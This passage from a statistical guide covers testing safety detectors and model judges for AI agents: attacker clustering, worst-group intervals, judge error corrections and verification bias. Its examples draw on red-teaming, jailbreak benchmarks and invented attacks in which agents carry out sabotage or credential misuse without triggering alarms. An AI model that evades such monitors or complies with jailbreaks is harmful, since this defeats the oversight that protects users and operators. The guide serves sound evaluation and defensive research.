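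From this they derive two conditions that together make a comparison sound. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that the published rates measure those probabilities. Suppose a rival company reports that attackers beat its detector "60% of the time", while the report on the invented detector gives 15%. The rival's figure is the share of 30 contractors who got at least one attack through in ten attempts, so the comparison lacks conceptual coherence. The matching figure for the invented detector is 63%, so the rival's detector no longer looks worse.

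Now suppose that 6 of the rival's 18 successful contractors had only got the agent to do things that no policy forbids. That is a failure of measurement validity, and correcting it lowers the rival's figure to 12 / 30, or 40%, so the rival now seems better. But its Wilson interval is 25% to 58%, and the other detector's interval also starts at 25%, so the two tests don't show which detector is better. A comparison that meets both conditions is meaningful, but it may still be too imprecise to use.

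Such mistakes are common enough to check for. One of the 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues took from the earlier study was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of ten requests about political activity. They also show that a judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two equally vulnerable systems, yet make one look vulnerable in 46% of cases and the other in 60%, if it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

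### What to record about each attacker

Readers can check the third part of the threat model only if the testers describe the attackers. A few lines about each attacker are enough, and the attackers can remain anonymous.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill | Four years of security testing, no experience with language models |
| Effort | 12 hours; 40 scored attempts and about 60 abandoned ones |
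| Access | Saw each alarm but no scores; did not know which detector was in use |
| Pay | Fixed fee, plus a bonus for each attack that got through |
| Tools | Wrote attacks by hand, then used a program to rephrase them |
| Contact | Shared notes with attacker D |

A bonus for every miss encourages an attacker to repeat one successful trick, which makes that person's attempts more alike, while a bonus for each new kind of miss encourages variety. If two of the five attackers share notes, their attempts partly form one cluster, and the test has fewer than five independent sources. An automated program counts as one attacker, even if it makes a thousand attacks using different random seeds.

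The testers should also record which types of attack each attacker tried. The detector missed 19 of the 40 invented runs that involved credential misuse or sabotage. If E had carried out nearly all of those runs, the difficulty of detecting these types would be enough to explain why the detector missed 18 of E's runs, and E might be no more skilled than the other attackers. Giving every attacker the same mix of types separates the effect of skill from the effect of attack type.

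The denominator of the success rate per attacker needs to include everyone who tried, including people who gave up after an hour and were left out of the results. The count of 339 participants in Anthropic's public demo, for example, could not serve as this denominator because it covers only people who had passed at least one question.

### Attackers the detector has not met

A detector trained on someone's earlier attacks may recognise that person's style. Anglin recommends splitting data by person, so that nobody's texts appear in both the training set and the test set, unless the classifier will only be used on the people it was trained on. A safety detector will mostly be used on people who weren't in its training data. Suppose the developers had trained the detector on earlier attacks by A and B. The detection rate is 96% for those two attackers and 77.5% (93 / 120) for the other three.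 The lower figure is the better estimate for a new attacker.

When there are few attackers, testers can hold out one attacker at a time, as they do with attack types. This solves only part of the problem, because an attacker who has spent weeks on earlier versions of the detector knows it better than a stranger would.

Human attackers can also find weaknesses that automated tests miss. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training a model to resist attacks spread over several messages. One existing defence, X-Boundary, raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe answers as follows.

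| Attacks | Conversations | Safe before | Safe with X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 516 | 54.5% | 97.9% |
| MultiBreak | 500 | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| MHJ (written by people) | 300 before, 537 with X-Boundary | 38.0% | 52.0% |

Neither MultiBreak nor MHJ was used in training, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the low result on MHJ. The human attacks were also the hardest before any defence, and the requests differ between the sets, so the table can't isolate the effect of having a human author. But a report based only on the first two rows would have been far too optimistic. Ma and colleagues replayed all the attacks from fixed scripts and acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

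### Volunteers, contractors and real attackers

A clustered interval describes the attackers who might have taken part in the test. It extends to real attackers only if the two groups are alike, and test attackers may be more or less effective than real ones. Contractors often have more skill and time than a typical abuser, and they risk nothing by failing. A real attacker may face a closed account or the police, and may stop after two attempts. On the other hand, contractors follow the test's rules, work towards goals someone else chose and stop when the contract ends, while a criminal group or a state can spend months on one target. Many volunteers take part because they enjoy the puzzle, so they may work hard on a clever trick and never attempt the slow, tedious fraud that an operator sees every week.

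The same limit applies to artificial attacks. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested defences against social engineering on 20 families of invented scenarios and calculated its intervals by resampling whole families. It cautions that these intervals describe variation among its own scenarios and don't guarantee anything about deployment. Adding a thousand scenarios by the same writers would narrow the intervals, but they still wouldn't show how much results vary in deployment.

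Operators with records of confirmed attacks can compare those attacks with the test attacks on observable features such as the number of attempts per account, the tools and the goals. If 70% of real attackers make one or two crude attempts, testers can report results for crude attempts separately and weight them by that share, as with attack types. The records omit attackers whom nobody noticed, who are likely to be the skilled ones, so weighting by the records will tend to make the detector look better than it is.

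How much the choice of attackers matters depends on the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measuring a rate from using red-teaming as an "existence proof". If one contractor gets the agent to delete a backup without triggering an alarm, the detector has that weakness, whoever the contractor was. But an estimate that the detector will miss 15% of real attacks is reliable only if the test attackers resemble real ones, so tests by five people the developer hired can support it only weakly.

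## Lowest and highest group results

The five attackers in the invented test had detection rates of 97.5%, 95%, 92.5%, 85% and 55%. A report could summarise these as "85% (55% to 97.5%)". The brackets contain the *range*, from the lowest group result to the highest, which describes how much the groups differed. Many readers would mistake it for a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty about one rate.

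The mistake is especially easy to make here because the interval for new attackers, which allows for clustering, was 55% to 96%, which happens to be almost the same as the range. If the testers added 45 attackers who varied as much as the first five, with 40 attempts each, the interval would narrow to about 80% to 90%. The range could only stay the same or widen, because the existing results, including E's 55%, would still be in it.

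If six attackers come from the same population, the sixth attacker's detection rate has a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five. Each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest rate, and equally likely to have the highest, so the sixth has a one in six chance of falling below the range and the same chance of falling above it (ignoring ties). After *G* attackers have been tested, the chance that the next one falls outside their range is 2 / (*G* + 1), so it takes 39 attackers for the range to have a 95% chance of containing the next one.

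### How far the extremes move by chance

Some group always has the lowest measured detection rate, even when the detector works equally well on all of them. Suppose ten independent groups of 20 attacks each have a true detection rate of 85%. Any one group has a 6.7% chance of 14 or fewer detections, so the chance that the lowest measured rate is 70% or less is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. The highest measured rate is 95% or more in 85% of such tests. A report could easily give a range of 70% to 95% for ten groups with the same true rate.

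The table shows the chance that the lowest group reads 70% or less when every true rate is 85%.

| | 10 attacks per group | 20 attacks per group | 40 attacks per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 groups | 63% | 29% | 6% |
| 10 groups | 86% | 50% | 11% |
| 20 groups | 98% | 75% | 21% |

If two developers test the same detector, the one who tests more types of attack will tend to report a lower minimum.

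Other measures of spread have this problem too. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of how unevenly a model performs across groups are too high on average, because sampling noise adds to the real differences. The slides *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) list the largest deviation and the variance among these summaries. According to the slides, the size of the error depends on how the analyst forms the groups, so spreads from two different groupings are not comparable.

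### Testing whether the groups differ

The usual check is a *chi-squared test*. It compares each group's catches and misses with what the overall rate predicts. If *d* is the difference between a group's catches and the expected number, then

χ² = sum over groups of (*d*² / expected catches + *d*² / expected misses)

At an 85% catch rate, each attacker's 40 attempts should give 34 catches and 6 misses. The squared differences between actual and expected catches add up to 194 across the five attackers, so χ² is 194/34 + 194/6, or 38.0. If the attackers had equal true rates, χ² would exceed 9.5 in 5% of tests and reach 38 in about one in nine million. The attackers clearly differ, but the test doesn't show whether the cause is their skill or the types of attack they chose.

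If the detector is tested on ten groups of 20 attacks and catches 14, 16, 16, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 18 and 19 of them, its detection rates range from 70% to 95%. But χ² is only 7.1, and groups with equal true rates would differ at least this much in 63% of tests.

The workshop slides also give a correction for the variance, which subtracts the average squared standard error of the groups and sets a negative result to zero. For the ten groups, the corrected variance is zero, so noise alone could explain the whole spread. The standard deviation between the five attackers falls only from 17.4 to 16.7 points.

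The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when any group's expected number of misses is below about five. If every group had the same miss rate, the expected number for the ten sabotage runs would be only 1.5. Software can instead assign the 30 misses at random among the 200 runs, thousands of times, and count how often the groups differ at least as much as they do in the real data.

A high *p*-value does not show that the groups are equal. With ten groups of 20, if nine had a true rate of 85% and one had 65%, the test would detect a difference only about three times in ten.

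### An interval for the worst group

Attacker E's rate was 22 out of 40, with an ordinary Wilson interval of 40% to 69%. That interval would be right if the testers had decided to study E before the test. But they picked E because its result was bad, and a group chosen for a bad result has probably had some bad luck.

With the ten equal groups, the ordinary 95% interval for the lowest-scoring group lies entirely below the true value of 85% in about 20% of tests, when it should do so in 2.5%.

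The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of groups. With five attackers, each gets a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. The chance that any of the five intervals misses its true rate is then at most about 5%, and this limit also applies to the interval for the worst attacker, whichever attacker that is.

| Worst group | Measured | Ordinary 95% interval | Adjusted for selection |
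|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker E, of 5 attackers | 22 / 40 = 55% | 40–69% | 36–73% |
| Sabotage, of 4 types | 3 / 10 = 30% | 11–60% | 8–67% |
| Lowest of the 10 equal groups | 14 / 20 = 70% | 48–85% | 39–89% |

The first two adjusted intervals still lie below 85%, so those weaknesses remain after the correction. The adjustment has to count every group the testers looked at. If they searched all 20 combinations of attacker and type for the worst one, they need to divide by 20.

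Running new attacks of the weak type and scoring only those is better than any correction, because the selection no longer biases the result and an ordinary interval is valid.

A report can then keep the range and the intervals apart:

> The detection rate was 85% (170 of 200; 95% interval for new attackers, 55% to 96%). The lowest rate for any single attacker was 55% (22 of 40; 95% interval adjusted for selection, 36% to 73%), and the highest was 97.5% (39 of 40).

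### Why the worst type might belong in the headline

If attackers learn that the invented detector catches 30% of sabotage and 95% of data theft, they can switch to sabotage, and the 85% average then overstates the protection. Whatever mix of the tested types they choose, the true detection rate can fall below the average but not below the lowest rate for any one type.

The same reasoning appears in an international biometrics standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3. It covers how to test the detectors that fingerprint readers and face scanners need to catch spoofs, such as a gelatine finger or a photo held up to the camera. The standard compares two systems on ten kinds of spoof. The first catches every spoof of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second catches 85% of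 the spoofs of each kind. In a security analysis the first system is worse, because an attacker who learns about the tenth kind can get in every time. The first system is better if something else keeps attackers from using the tenth kind.

The standard therefore defines its main error rate for one kind of spoof, or "species", at a time. Spoofs of the same species share a production method, such as fake fingers made from one recipe. The *attack presentation classification error rate*, or APCER, is the share of attacks with the same species that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine. A second measure is the APCER of the "most successful" species within a given *attack potential*. The standard defines attack potential as the capability to attack a system given the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation, so this measure covers only attacks that a given class of attacker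 could carry out.

An average miss rate can hide large differences between groups. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, from the US standards agency NIST, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms on about 20,000 images of attempts to fool a face scanner. One algorithm, kakao-001, was tested on spotting people who hide their identity. With its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 0% of one type of attack and 82% of another. Its miss rate was about 13% when all the attack images for that task were pooled.

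The argument is strongest when all the types serve the same goal. Someone who wants to unlock another person's phone will use whichever of silicone or gelatine works. The four types in the invented test serve different goals, and a thief who wants customer data gains nothing from sabotage. For that thief, the relevant figure is the lowest result among methods of stealing data. Ngan and colleagues score impersonation and evasion as separate tasks, since the operator of a bank login worries about impersonation and the operator of a watchlist worries about evasion.

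### Noise in the minimum

The first objection to using the worst type's result as the headline figure is that this result may be mostly due to chance. In *An Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection of Fingerprint Biometric Systems*, Goicoechea-Telleria, Fernandez-Saavedra and colleagues (2016) applied a draft of the standard to four fingerprint sensors. In attacks with the finger owner's cooperation, the optical sensor accepted 33% of silicone fingers, 28% of gelatine fingers and 27% of fresh Play-Doh fingers. The silicone rate comes from only two acceptances in six attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 10% to 70%. The other two materials had about 30 attempts each.

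Testers can reduce this problem by giving every type the same, reasonably large number of attempts. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric logins, does this in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021). A laboratory makes 14 types of spoof for each of 15 people and tries each spoof ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type. To meet a 7% limit, a system may accept at most 10 of the 150 attempts for each type.

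If attempts are independent, a system that truly accepts 5% of attempts for each of the 14 species, which is within the limit, still has an 86% chance of failing by exceeding 10 acceptances in 150 attempts on at least one species. With a true rate of 3%, the chance of failing is 8%. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) acknowledges that vendors will aim well below the limit for this reason. This errs on the side of safety when issuing a certificate, but it also means that the highest observed rate tends to overestimate the highest true rate, so the adjusted interval should be reported next to it.

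The 2025 rules handle chance more explicitly in an optional comparison of age, gender and skin-tone groups. This comparison limits wrongly rejected users to 6% for each group, a threshold chosen from simulations so that a group that is no different has less than a 5% chance of being flagged.

### How finely to split the types

The lowest rate also depends on how the testers define the event types. If they merged sabotage with credential misuse, the combined rate would be 21 / 40, and the lowest rate in the invented test would rise from 30% to 52.5% without any change to the detector. A critic can also split types until one has a detection rate of zero.

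Some splits reveal a real weakness. Ngan and colleagues tested photo attacks twice, once with the photo's edge and the attacker's hands in view and once zoomed in to hide both. On the evasion task, an algorithm called aware-002 missed 8% of the first kind and 31% of the second. A single "photo" category would have shown a miss rate of about 20% and hidden the fact that attackers could evade detection more often by holding the photo closer.

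However, no list of types can be complete. ISO/IEC notes that differences in thickness, moisture, age and mixture make it easy to define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint, and that testers cannot assume results for one set of materials apply to another. The lowest result in a test is therefore the lowest only among the types tested.

A practical solution is to have someone other than the developer choose the list before the test. The FIDO Alliance has the laboratory choose the species, subject to approval by the Alliance's secretariat, and requires four of them to be tailored to the technology in the product. Under its 2025 rules for face verification, a system may accept at most 7% of the spoofs in any one species and must accept less than 4% of all spoofs together. A detector therefore fails if it does badly on one species, even with a good average, or if it is mediocre on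 all of them.

### Attacks that are hard to carry out

A detector may perform worst on a type of attack that hardly anyone can carry out. Using that result as the headline figure would understate the protection against ordinary attackers, and might lead developers to neglect the attacks they see every day. Grading attacks by difficulty addresses this problem. The 2021 FIDO rules use three levels, shown here for face recognition.

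| Level | Time | Expertise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Printed photo from social media |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Paper mask, or video with blinking |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Silicone or theatrical mask |

Certification covers six species from level A and eight from level B. If sabotage required expert skill in the invented test and the other three types did not, the report could give a worst rate of 60% against ordinary attackers, from credential misuse, and 30% against experts, who can use the easy methods as well as the hard one.

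The grades are less reliable than the counts. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues scored their ten materials with a scheme from general IT security testing, and all ten received the same grade, "Basic". They list the difficulty of measuring attack potential among their lessons. Grades also go out of date. The FIDO Alliance expects to revise its levels as knowledge of how to mount the attacks spreads, and the skill needed to attack an AI agent can drop from expert to layman on the day someone publishes a script for the attack.

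Naming in the report the type of attack that the detector misses most often can help attackers choose it. Ngan and colleagues published error rates for every type of attack but described only the types that several developers' algorithms detect well. Testers of a safety detector can do the same, and give the details of the poorly detected types to the developer and the operators who need them.

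## Wrong labels and unreviewed cases

Calculating detection and false-alarm rates requires knowing which runs contain an event. The testers in the invented test know because they planted the attacks, but in real traffic a *judge*, a person or a model, has to decide and can make mistakes. Reviewers also seldom look at runs that set off no alarm, so they rarely see the events the detector missed.

### Ten thousand marked runs, 95 real events

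Suppose a model judge reads one million real runs, of which 100 contain an event. It correctly flags 95% of the events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs.

| | Runs | Judge marks as events | Detector also flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 100 | 95 | 81 |
| Harmless runs | 999,900 | 9,999 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **10,094** | **91** |

The judge marks 10,094 runs as events, but only 95 of them are real. The detector flags 85% of those 95 and, if its errors are independent of the judge's, 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 91 of the 10,094, so its measured detection rate is about 1%, although its true rate is 85%. The measured rate would stay above 80% only if the judge wrongly marked no more than about five harmless runs in the million.

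The other two rates barely change. Measured against the same labels, the false-alarm rate is still 0.10%, and precision is 8.4% instead of 7.8%. Events are much more common among the alarms than in the traffic as a whole, so the judge's mistakes affect precision less.

Assuming that the judge and the detector make independent mistakes is optimistic, though. If both are built on the same language model, they may wrongly flag the same harmless runs, such as a security student's homework. If the judge's 9,999 mistakes included all 1,000 of the detector's false alarms, the detector's measured precision would be almost 100%.

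An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for labelling errors, because it treats the labels as true. garak, a tool that looks for failures in the output of language models, ranks its detectors by F1, as its *Detector Quality Metrics* explains. People labelled some of the cases and language models labelled others, and the 95% intervals come from resampling the labelled cases 10,000 times. If a tenth of the labels in a balanced set were wrong, a perfect detector would score an F1 of 0.90 instead of 1, and adding more cases with the same error rate would only narrow the interval around 0.90.

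### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect on the total. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of events that the judge marks, *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly marks, and *p* the share of all runs that it marks. Then

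*p* = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f* = *f* + *b* × (*t* − *f*)

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The denominator is Peirce's score for the judge, which recent papers call Youden's *J*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes *J* is above zero, meaning that the judge does better than random guessing.

For the million runs, the formula gives (0.010094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or exactly 100 events. This count is right only because *f* is exactly 1%. Estimating *f* as 0.9% would give 1,163 events, and estimating it as 1.1% would give −965. When *f* is much larger than the base rate, *p* and *f* are nearly equal, so a small error in *f* can be larger than *p* − *f*. To get the count right to within 50 events either way, human labellers would have to check the judge on about 17 million harmless runs.

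The same correction works well on the 1,085 flagged runs. If *f* is anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the corrected count is 84 to 86 events. A model judge can therefore give a reasonably good count of the events the detector caught, but not of the 15 it missed among a million other runs.

It also works when events are common, as in a test where attackers often succeed. Lee and colleagues show that the judge's raw figure is too high when the true share is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *t*) and too low when it is above. For this judge, that threshold is 17%, where the two kinds of mistake cancel.

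### Putting the judge's uncertainty into the interval

Testers estimate *t* and *f* from a sample that people have labelled too, so both are uncertain. With *n* runs that only the judge has read, *m*₁ human-labelled events and *m*₀ human-labelled harmless runs, Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected rate as

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *b*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *b*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀) / (*t* − *f*)

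Suppose a judge marks 30% of 2,000 attack runs as successful. On 100 successes and 100 failures that people have labelled, it recognised 90% of the successes and wrongly marked 5% of the failures. The corrected rate is 29.4%, with a margin of 4.7 points either way. Treating *t* and *f* as exact would give 2.4 points. Even an unlimited supply of judged runs would only bring the margin down to 4.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. (Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary cases to each count, which helps when the counts are small.)

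In their simulations, which used a much weaker judge, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

A bootstrap can also do this when cases come in clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, after checking it on 164 pairs. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds redrew whole papers, drew new values for the judge's two error rates, and applied the correction. In a detector test, each round would redraw attackers instead of papers. But if the judge made no mistakes in the human-labelled sample, the bootstrap treats it as perfect, because an observed rate of 0% stays at 0% in every round.

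Some evaluations only need to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit α on the true rate into a limit on the judge's rate, *f* + α(*t* − *f*), then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's rate, *t* and *f*. With the judge from the last example and 5,000 judged runs, showing at 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of attacks succeed requires the judge to mark fewer than 10.1% as successes. Showing that fewer than 1% succeed requires it to mark fewer than 2.3%, which will hardly ever happen with a judge that wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes. People could show the same thing directly by labelling 299 runs and finding no successes.

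Whether to use human labels to check a judge or to measure the rate directly therefore depends on the base rate. Lee and colleagues work out when checking a judge gives the lower variance. If the event is rare and the judge is equally accurate on runs with and without it, the judge's error rate must be below the base rate. For an event that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, the judge would have to be right more than 99.99% of the time. None of seven judges they tested met the condition even on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers and neither outcome is rare. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

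### A judge that flags 38% of safe answers

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons shows how far a published error rate can be from the actual rate. Maple and colleagues used a group of language models to judge whether each answer was hazardous, and compared its judgments with human labels on 859 answers. The group judged 16.4% of the hazardous answers safe and 37.9% of the safe ones hazardous. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few hazardous answers, even if it wrongly flagged more safe ones, and it was the best-balanced of the candidates they tried.

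In the benchmark itself, this judge marked 11.08% of answers as hazardous without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. Both figures are below 37.9%, the measured rate at which it wrongly marks safe answers, so the Rogan-Gladen correction turns them into −59% and −42%. A share of answers can't be negative, so the measured error rates can't hold for the benchmark's answers. If the judge does better than guessing on those answers, it wrongly marks at most 18.65% of the safe ones given with a jailbreak, less than half the measured rate. The rates may differ because the human-labelled answers came from only 15 original requests and a different set of systems, while the benchmark used 264 requests.

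The human labels are also limited, because only one person labelled each answer after the first 40. Nine reviewers labelled those 40 and agreed well, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict.

Maple and colleagues conclude that the absolute rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates", but that the judge was stable enough for relative grades. A system's grade depends mostly on its hazardous-answer rate divided by that of a reference system. They hope that dividing the rates cancels part of the judge's error, but warn that the error may differ between attacks, hazards and systems.

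Dividing a system's rate by the reference's doesn't remove the judge's error, even if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose the true rate of hazardous answers is 20% for the system and 5% for the reference. The ratio is 4, which is graded "Poor". With the judge's published error rates, the measured rates would be 47% and 40%, a ratio of 1.17, and the system would be graded "Good". Subtracting is safer, because a constant *f* cancels and the difference only shrinks by the factor *t* − *f*. With either method, the order of the two systems stays the same as long as the judge has the same error rates on both.

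### When the judge treats two systems differently

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between the language models it grades. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known solutions, and a model judge decided which answers were correct. In biology, the judge's *t* − *f* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, with Mistral Large as the judge.

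| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates gave a worse result than no correction, and the true value fell well outside the interval. Because the formula divides by *t* − *f*, a small value of *t* − *f* magnifies any mismatch between the models. Using separate error rates for each model avoids this false confidence, but the interval is then too wide to be useful.

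PPI++ starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the large set and on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a useless judge adds little error. Here PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased when the share of events differs between the two sets. This is a problem for rare events because testers usually add extra events to the human-labelled sample, since a random one would contain almost none. Rogan-Gladen allows the share to differ but requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both sets.

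Fiedler recommends publishing *t*, *f* and *t* − *f* for each system, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when *t* − *f* is low or differs between systems. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

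Comparing two detectors by the attacks that get past them carries the same risk. If one detector blocks blatant answers and lets evasive ones through, the judge must label harder cases for that detector, so the judge's error rates on those cases need a separate check.

### Reviewing only the alarms

Unreviewed cases would be a problem even if human reviewers made no mistakes. Suppose they review all 1,085 flagged runs, find the 85 events, and look at nothing else. They then know only about events the detector caught, so its detection rate appears to be 100%.

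Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors tend to order a biopsy only after a suspicious test result. In a made-up example from *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008), a scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each count up to its whole group gives about 67 cancers among patients with an abnormal scan (50 × 100/75) and 50 among those with a normal scan (5 × 400/40). The corrected detection rate is 67 / 117, or 57%.

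The correction is unbiased if who had a biopsy depended only on the scan result, but a difference of a few missed cancers can change the corrected rate greatly. If there had been two missed cancers among the 40 instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%.

Rare events make this much worse. Suppose reviewers add 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find no events. The corrected detection rate is then 100%. If they had found one event, it would represent about 200 events among all unflagged runs, and the rate would be 85 / 285, or 30%. Even if they find none, by the rule of three, events could still occur in up to 0.06% of unflagged runs, or about 600 in 998,915, so the detection rate could be as low as 85 / 685, or about 12%. To rule out a rate below 50%, reviewers would need to check about 35,000 unflagged runs and find no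 events, which would take almost 6,000 hours at ten minutes per run.

Checking unflagged runs less thoroughly than flagged ones also biases the accuracy estimates. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both the detection rate and the share of healthy people whom the test clears. In its example study of blood clots in the lung, only 57 of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan had the definitive X-ray. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. An operator does much the same by having people review every flagged run and assuming that all other runs were harmless unless somebody complains.

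### Missed jailbreaks by domain and model

Partial review can also distort the measured quality of a judge. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted jailbreaks with an automated judge built on GPT-5.4-mini. The judge scores how fully an answer complies, how relevant it is and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. It counts a success only if all three scores are high enough. Red team members labelled 600 answers to check the judge. All percentages in the table are rounded, and the brackets give 95% Wilson intervals.

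| | Failed attempts counted as jailbreaks | Real jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Domain:* biological | 0 of 20, or 0% (0–16%) | 20 of 60, or 33% (23–46%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66, or 8% (3–17%) | 8 of 42, or 19% (10–33%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92, or 0% (0–4%) | 5 of 44, or 11% (5–24%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85, or 1% (0–6%) | 14 of 52, or 27% (17–40%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91, or 2% (1–8%) | 11 of 48, or 23% (13–37%) |
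| *Model:* Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100, or 0% (0–4%) | none to miss |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100, or 2% (1–7%) | none to miss |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87, or 5% (2–11%) | 21 of 85, or 25% (17–35%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67, or 3% (1–10%) | 37 of 161, or 23% (17–30%) |
| **All** | **8 of 354, or 2% (1–4%)** | **58 of 246, or 24% (19–29%)** |

Timm and colleagues conclude that the tests may have produced more jailbreaks than the judge counted, but that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. The judge's miss rates for Gemini and Grok are similar, which supports the second conclusion for those two models. Its miss rates for Claude and GPT are unknown, because the final labels contain no jailbreaks of either model.

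The miss rates may also be too low. For Gemini and Grok, the team sampled about equal numbers of answers that the judge had flagged as jailbreaks and answers that it had not. Of the 206 unflagged answers, 58 were real jailbreaks. If the judge had flagged only 10% of the full set of answers, reweighting the sample to match would put the share of missed jailbreaks at roughly 72%. The report does not give the weights needed to correct the miss rates.

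During the check, the team also relabelled the 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without showing the reviewers either verdict, and 18 labels changed. GPT-5.5 went from five jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed, to none. Relabelling only the disagreements can lower the judge's error rates but never raise them, because cases where the judge and the human made the same mistake are not reviewed.

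The misses matter most for the leaderboard's main count, the number of "universal" jailbreaks, which must succeed on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. If the judge misses a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that works every time would appear to work on about 67% of requests and would usually fall short. The judge did find universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, so it probably misses fewer successes when the answers are blatant. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than zero in cyber, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

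### Sampling unflagged runs by score

Reviewers can make better use of 5,000 reviews by looking where missed events are likely to be. An event that only just failed to set off an alarm has a score just below the threshold. The reviewers choose high-scoring runs more often, then give each event they find a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum over the events found of 1 / (chance of selection)

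The weights correct for the uneven selection, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every unflagged run had some chance of being selected. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) chooses runs in batches and adapts the selection as labels come in. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) compares two ways of drawing such samples, and notes that labels collected to estimate one measure, such as F1, can also be used to estimate others.

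Suppose the reviewers sample 4,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and 1,000 of the other 978,915. Each event they find in the high-scoring group now represents 5 events instead of 200. If they find three events in that group and none in the other, they estimate 15 missed events and a detection rate of 85%.

Even with a clean sample of 1,000, the lower band could still contain almost 3,000 events. Without further assumptions, the lower limit on the detection rate is therefore 3%, which is worse than the 12% from plain random sampling. The weighted sample gives a tighter limit only if the testers can say that at least a certain share of missed events falls in the upper band.

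| Smallest share of misses in the upper band | Lowest detection rate, no events found there | Lowest detection rate, three found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 69% |
| 80% | 82% | 64% |
| 50% | 74% | 52% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 2% (scores carry no information) | 10% | 4% |

For a clean sample, even a weak assumption improves the bound. The upper band holds 2% of the unflagged runs, and the bound improves on 12% if that band contains more than about 2.5% of the missed events.

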